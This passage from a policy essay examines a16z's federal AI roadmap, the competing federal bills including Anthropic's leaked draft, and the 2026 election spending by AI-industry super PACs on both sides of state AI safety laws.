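a16z's reply is that it does want federal legislation. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which appeared around December 2025, proposes nine "pillars". Most of them concern punishing harmful uses or supporting the industry through research, training and infrastructure. The pillar on transparency would have developers of base models answer five sets of questions:

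- Who built the model?
- When did they release it, and what period does its training data cover?
- What are its intended uses, and what kinds of input and output does it support?
- Which languages does it support?
- What are its licence or terms of service?

The roadmap would exempt less powerful models. The disclosures it proposes would be useful to customers, but none of them is about danger. It wouldn't require developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish a safety framework or report incidents, so it would displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing their main duties.

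The roadmap does suggest that a federal office should test models for national security capabilities, including help with biological attacks and "the ability to evade human control". This partly meets the critics' objection, since the ability to evade control is a property of the model, not a use of it. But the roadmap gives the office no power to demand access to a model before release, or to stop the release if tests find dangerous capabilities.

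a16z is also less hostile to procedures than its criticism of the RAISE Act suggests. The roadmap would require providers of AI services to develop protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. A careless company could comply with that on paper as well. Presumably a16z thinks that the harm is serious enough, and the protocol useful enough, to justify the cost, which is just what Wiener and Bores think about catastrophic risk.

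### Two attempts at a federal standard

In March 2026 the White House published proposals for Congress that included preempting certain state laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Two later drafts offered more in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Anthropic circulated its own bill among lawmakers, and Politico published the leaked text on October 16.

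| | a16z's roadmap | Great American AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Publish basic facts about each base model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents | Undergo outside evaluation; provisions on security, loss of containment and automated AI research |
| Outside checks | A federal office tests for national security risks | Licensed auditors, within a year and then every six months | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
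| Power to block a model | None | Federal and state attorneys general may seek injunctions over violations | Only the Commerce Department, by persuading a federal court that a catastrophe is imminent |
| State laws displaced | Rules on model development | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The Great American AI Act would give critics much of what they ask for. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed, mainly because the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would address inadequate ones like xAI's. The Act should also burden Little Tech less than the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act exempts any developer with $50 million or less in revenue, while the state laws impose some light duties on frontier developers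 of any size.

Bullock still judges the draft "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. If the clause displaced only the three states' frontier laws, Bullock would consider it a very reasonable trade. But no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expects courts to read the phrase more broadly. Many state laws don't separate development from use. A state ban on chatbots encouraging suicide, for instance, sounds like a rule about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. a16z's proposed boundary between federal and state power has the same problem.

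Other critics objected to more than the preemption clause. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. On July 23 the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This bill is close to the trade Bullock wanted. Its preemption targets the three states' frontier laws and explicitly exempts child safety laws, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

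Anthropic's draft would displace much the same laws but offers less in return. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only over an imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, and only if that risk met the state laws' thresholds for casualties or damage. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim links to Bores as another critic of the draft.

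Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for "a very strong federal standard", and that a revised draft would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nothing like a very strong standard, and that the government should be able to block a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards. Cimino defended requiring a court's approval as a guard against abuse. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators need no licence.

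As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act or any other general AI standard, and it has not preempted the state laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's and Colorado's new laws are due to take effect.

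## Whether industry money shapes the argument

Congress will decide whether a federal standard replaces the state laws, and a16z's founders have spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who gets elected to it. Critics also point to a16z's investments and to the former partners who took government jobs. These critics are responding to the firm or its founders, not to the essays Ramaswamy wrote with Perault.

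### What a16z invests in

In January 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies, published a survey of 18 a16z investments. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, describes them as among the firm's "most notorious" and says the list is not an overview of the portfolio. The list includes AI companion apps that Johnston links to suicide, a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models that mostly target identifiable women, and gambling and financial companies. Johnston alleges that many of the companies knowingly broke rules or designed products to exploit gaps in consumer protection. a16z did not respond to a request for comment.

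One of the 18 is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from a16z's Speedrun program in October 2025. The company uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts, so that AI-generated advertising looks like posts from ordinary people. Its founder, who used to make AI-generated advertising for food supplements, said such advertising "should definitely be like kind of illegal".

A list of the worst cases shows that a16z owns stakes in businesses that stricter consumer laws would hurt, but not how much of its portfolio is harmful. Most of the allegations, however, concern harmful uses of technology, which Perault and Ramaswamy want states to punish. If states followed their advice, several of these companies would risk penalties.

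The conflict of interest is clearer in the moratorium, which a16z also supported. Johnston concedes that some of the deceptive products may not explicitly violate current law. A state that wanted to stop them might therefore need a new law aimed at AI, and the moratorium would probably have kept the state from enforcing it.

### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). It supports candidates of both parties. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) describes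 its goal as light regulation under a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, which is close to a16z's own position.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026, according to the newsletter Citation Needed. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million by the end of March. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles election filings, shows total receipts of $75.5 million by then, so four people had provided almost all the money. The tracker lists the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz as personal donations, not the firm's, which matters legally but hardly affects an argument about the founders' motives.

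The group says it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, far more than the super PAC's filings show. The gap might come from pledges, or from gifts to its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

Latin Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a16z and its founders had together put more than $115 million into federal politics by May 2026, more than any other known donor. Leading the Future accounts for only part of that total, which also reflects the firm's interest in cryptocurrency.

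Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denies that the group opposes regulation. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he calls for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and says the group is not against state laws, since it supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

### Access to government, and who speaks for Little Tech

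Johnston also writes that former a16z partners have taken key government roles. President Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner, as a senior White House policy adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner, to run the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring. Kupor's agency has little to do with state AI laws. Krishnan's job is much more relevant to the dispute, but his appointment alone doesn't show that a16z's views determined any policy.

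The founders' own words are better evidence of access. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick quotes a 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz explain their support for Trump. They describe a three-hour dinner at Trump's golf club, where they discussed his plans for AI, and complain that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden. Masnick concludes that their real complaint "was never about *policy*". That goes too far, because they also criticize Biden's approach to AI in some detail on the podcast, and Ramaswamy was making the Commerce Clause argument against SB 1047 within weeks of it. The founders had also met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they had access to senior officials before Trump returned to office.

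Masnick makes a more useful point about Little Tech, writing that the founders' talk of defending startups "always rang hollow" because Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years. As a director, Andreessen has a duty to Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, whose interests often conflict with those of startups. Still, a venture capital firm makes its money by backing young companies, so a16z would have good reason to worry about their legal bills even if Andreessen had no ties to Meta.

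The super PAC's choices are stronger evidence against the Little Tech claim than the board seat. Its other main donors are the president of OpenAI and his wife, and the Associated Press describes it as funded by investors in OpenAI. Leading the Future's most expensive known campaign was against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which mainly burdens the largest frontier developers and would affect most startups only indirectly, if those developers stopped releasing open models. A lobby for startups would presumably fight hardest against laws like Colorado's, which apply to organizations of any size.

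### The race in New York's 12th district

Assembly member Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat Jerry Nadler was leaving. In November 2025, before Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future announced that it would target him. According to CNBC, the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the act than the one New York adopted. The group spent about $8 million to keep him out of Congress, though it came to support his law as adopted.

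It argued publicly that Bores held extreme views and that Anthropic had bought him. In Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Vlasto says the group had predicted from the start that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions on Bores. Bores replied that "AI megadonors" had pledged $10 million to stop him because his law frightened them. He called the race "one ideology versus another" rather than a contest between companies.

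Leading the Future also said in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. The dates don't support this, because Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and named Bores as a target that November, and Anthropic didn't give $20 million to the rival side until February 2026. In Rogelberg's article, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, makes a more plausible version of the claim. He thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's earlier work on AI legislation, not to its election spending.

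Bores's supporters far outspent his opponents. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) reports that Think Big, a Leading the Future affiliate, spent $8.16 million against him. According to Transformer, Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the rival network Public First, spent $15.03 million supporting him, about four-fifths of all its spending on candidates. Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the pro-safety groups. Transformer also records donations to Bores from AI company employees, including $186,000 from Anthropic staff by early June and, more surprisingly, $57,500 from OpenAI staff.

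Bores lost the primary to Assembly member Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026. Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that later criticized Anthropic's draft bill, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash had nearly won him the race. Calvin also noted that the group did not celebrate the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The backlash may well have helped Bores, but $19 million of support is a simpler explanation for much of his rise.

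The result was also a poor test of what voters thought about AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Lasher told the two AI companies on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

The spending may have been aimed less at Manhattan's voters than at other politicians. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the industry wanted members of Congress to see "complete political destruction" as the result of regulating it. Kovacevich agrees that such spending is partly a signal, but he thinks Public First was also signaling that it would support anyone who champions regulation. If Leading the Future hoped to scare off state legislators, it did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed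 to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate, won his race the same day Bores lost, and promised to continue.

### Anthropic's money and the charge of capture

a16z's reply to critics of its influence is its Little Tech argument, that incumbents use complex rules to keep startups out. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Anthropic is the obvious suspect, since it supports state laws that a16z opposes and has paid for some of the politics around them.

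Anthropic's $20 million went to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to opponents of regulation. It prohibited any use of the money on elections. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

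The restriction limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that can pay for its educational work with Anthropic's money has more left over for elections. Public First Action gave about $15 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Carson says the effort had already raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic gave anything, which suggests it isn't simply the company's creation. But this is hard to check because Public First Action, like nonprofits used by the other side, does not disclose its donors.

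The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the RAISE Act very well. An incumbent that wanted to drive out smaller rivals would ask for rules that small companies must also obey, but the act puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and companies like it. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill is a better example of capture, because the self-certified evaluators it proposed would have evaluated Anthropic itself.

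Bores overstates his case too. After his defeat, he told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that the RAISE Act's opponents were a small part of Silicon Valley that wants "no regulation on AI whatsoever". But Leading the Future accepted the final act, and a16z's federal roadmap includes some duties on developers. Bores has since founded Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to help AI advocacy groups agree on an agenda.

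### The November results

Most of the candidates the two networks backed won their primaries, but this is little evidence of the networks' influence, because super PACs often give to candidates who were going to win anyway. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

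White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists how the two networks fared in some of the closer races on November 3:

| Race | Spending | Outcome in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary | Buckhout lost |
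| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. Annie Andrews had called Graham, her opponent, "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. Leading the Future's losses are therefore probably better evidence of a bad year for Republicans than of how voters view preemption.

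They do weaken the claim that a16z's founders can buy the Congress they want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and elections are not the only way to influence legislation. In a survey that Gioino cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but in polling that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. Donors and lobbyists probably have the most influence on issues like this, which most people have an opinion about but few vote on.

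### How much the money should count

The money is a reason to be careful with claims about cost. Perault and Ramaswamy say that state laws are expensive for startups, and their firm would profit if those laws disappeared. Their claim may still be true, but someone else should check the numbers. The same problem affects their proposal that companies report compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, because companies that dislike a law would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and outsiders couldn't verify the reports. Anthropic's word can't replace an independent check either, because if a company of its size finds a safety law cheap to obey, that is weak evidence about the cost to a startup.

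The money also affects whose problems Congress hears about. Both a16z and Anthropic can afford to draft federal legislation and fund political activity around it. A startup without a general counsel or a person wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm can't. State attorneys general and legislators are among the few participants who represent such people and don't depend on either company, though they have an interest in keeping their own powers.

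None of this settles whether a16z is right about the law or the policy. Without Andreessen and Horowitz's donations, the *Pike* test would be the same, and punishing a bioweapon's user would still come too late to prevent the attack. Critics who dismiss Ramaswamy's arguments because of who pays him would also have to dismiss the case for the RAISE Act because Anthropic's money helped its sponsor.
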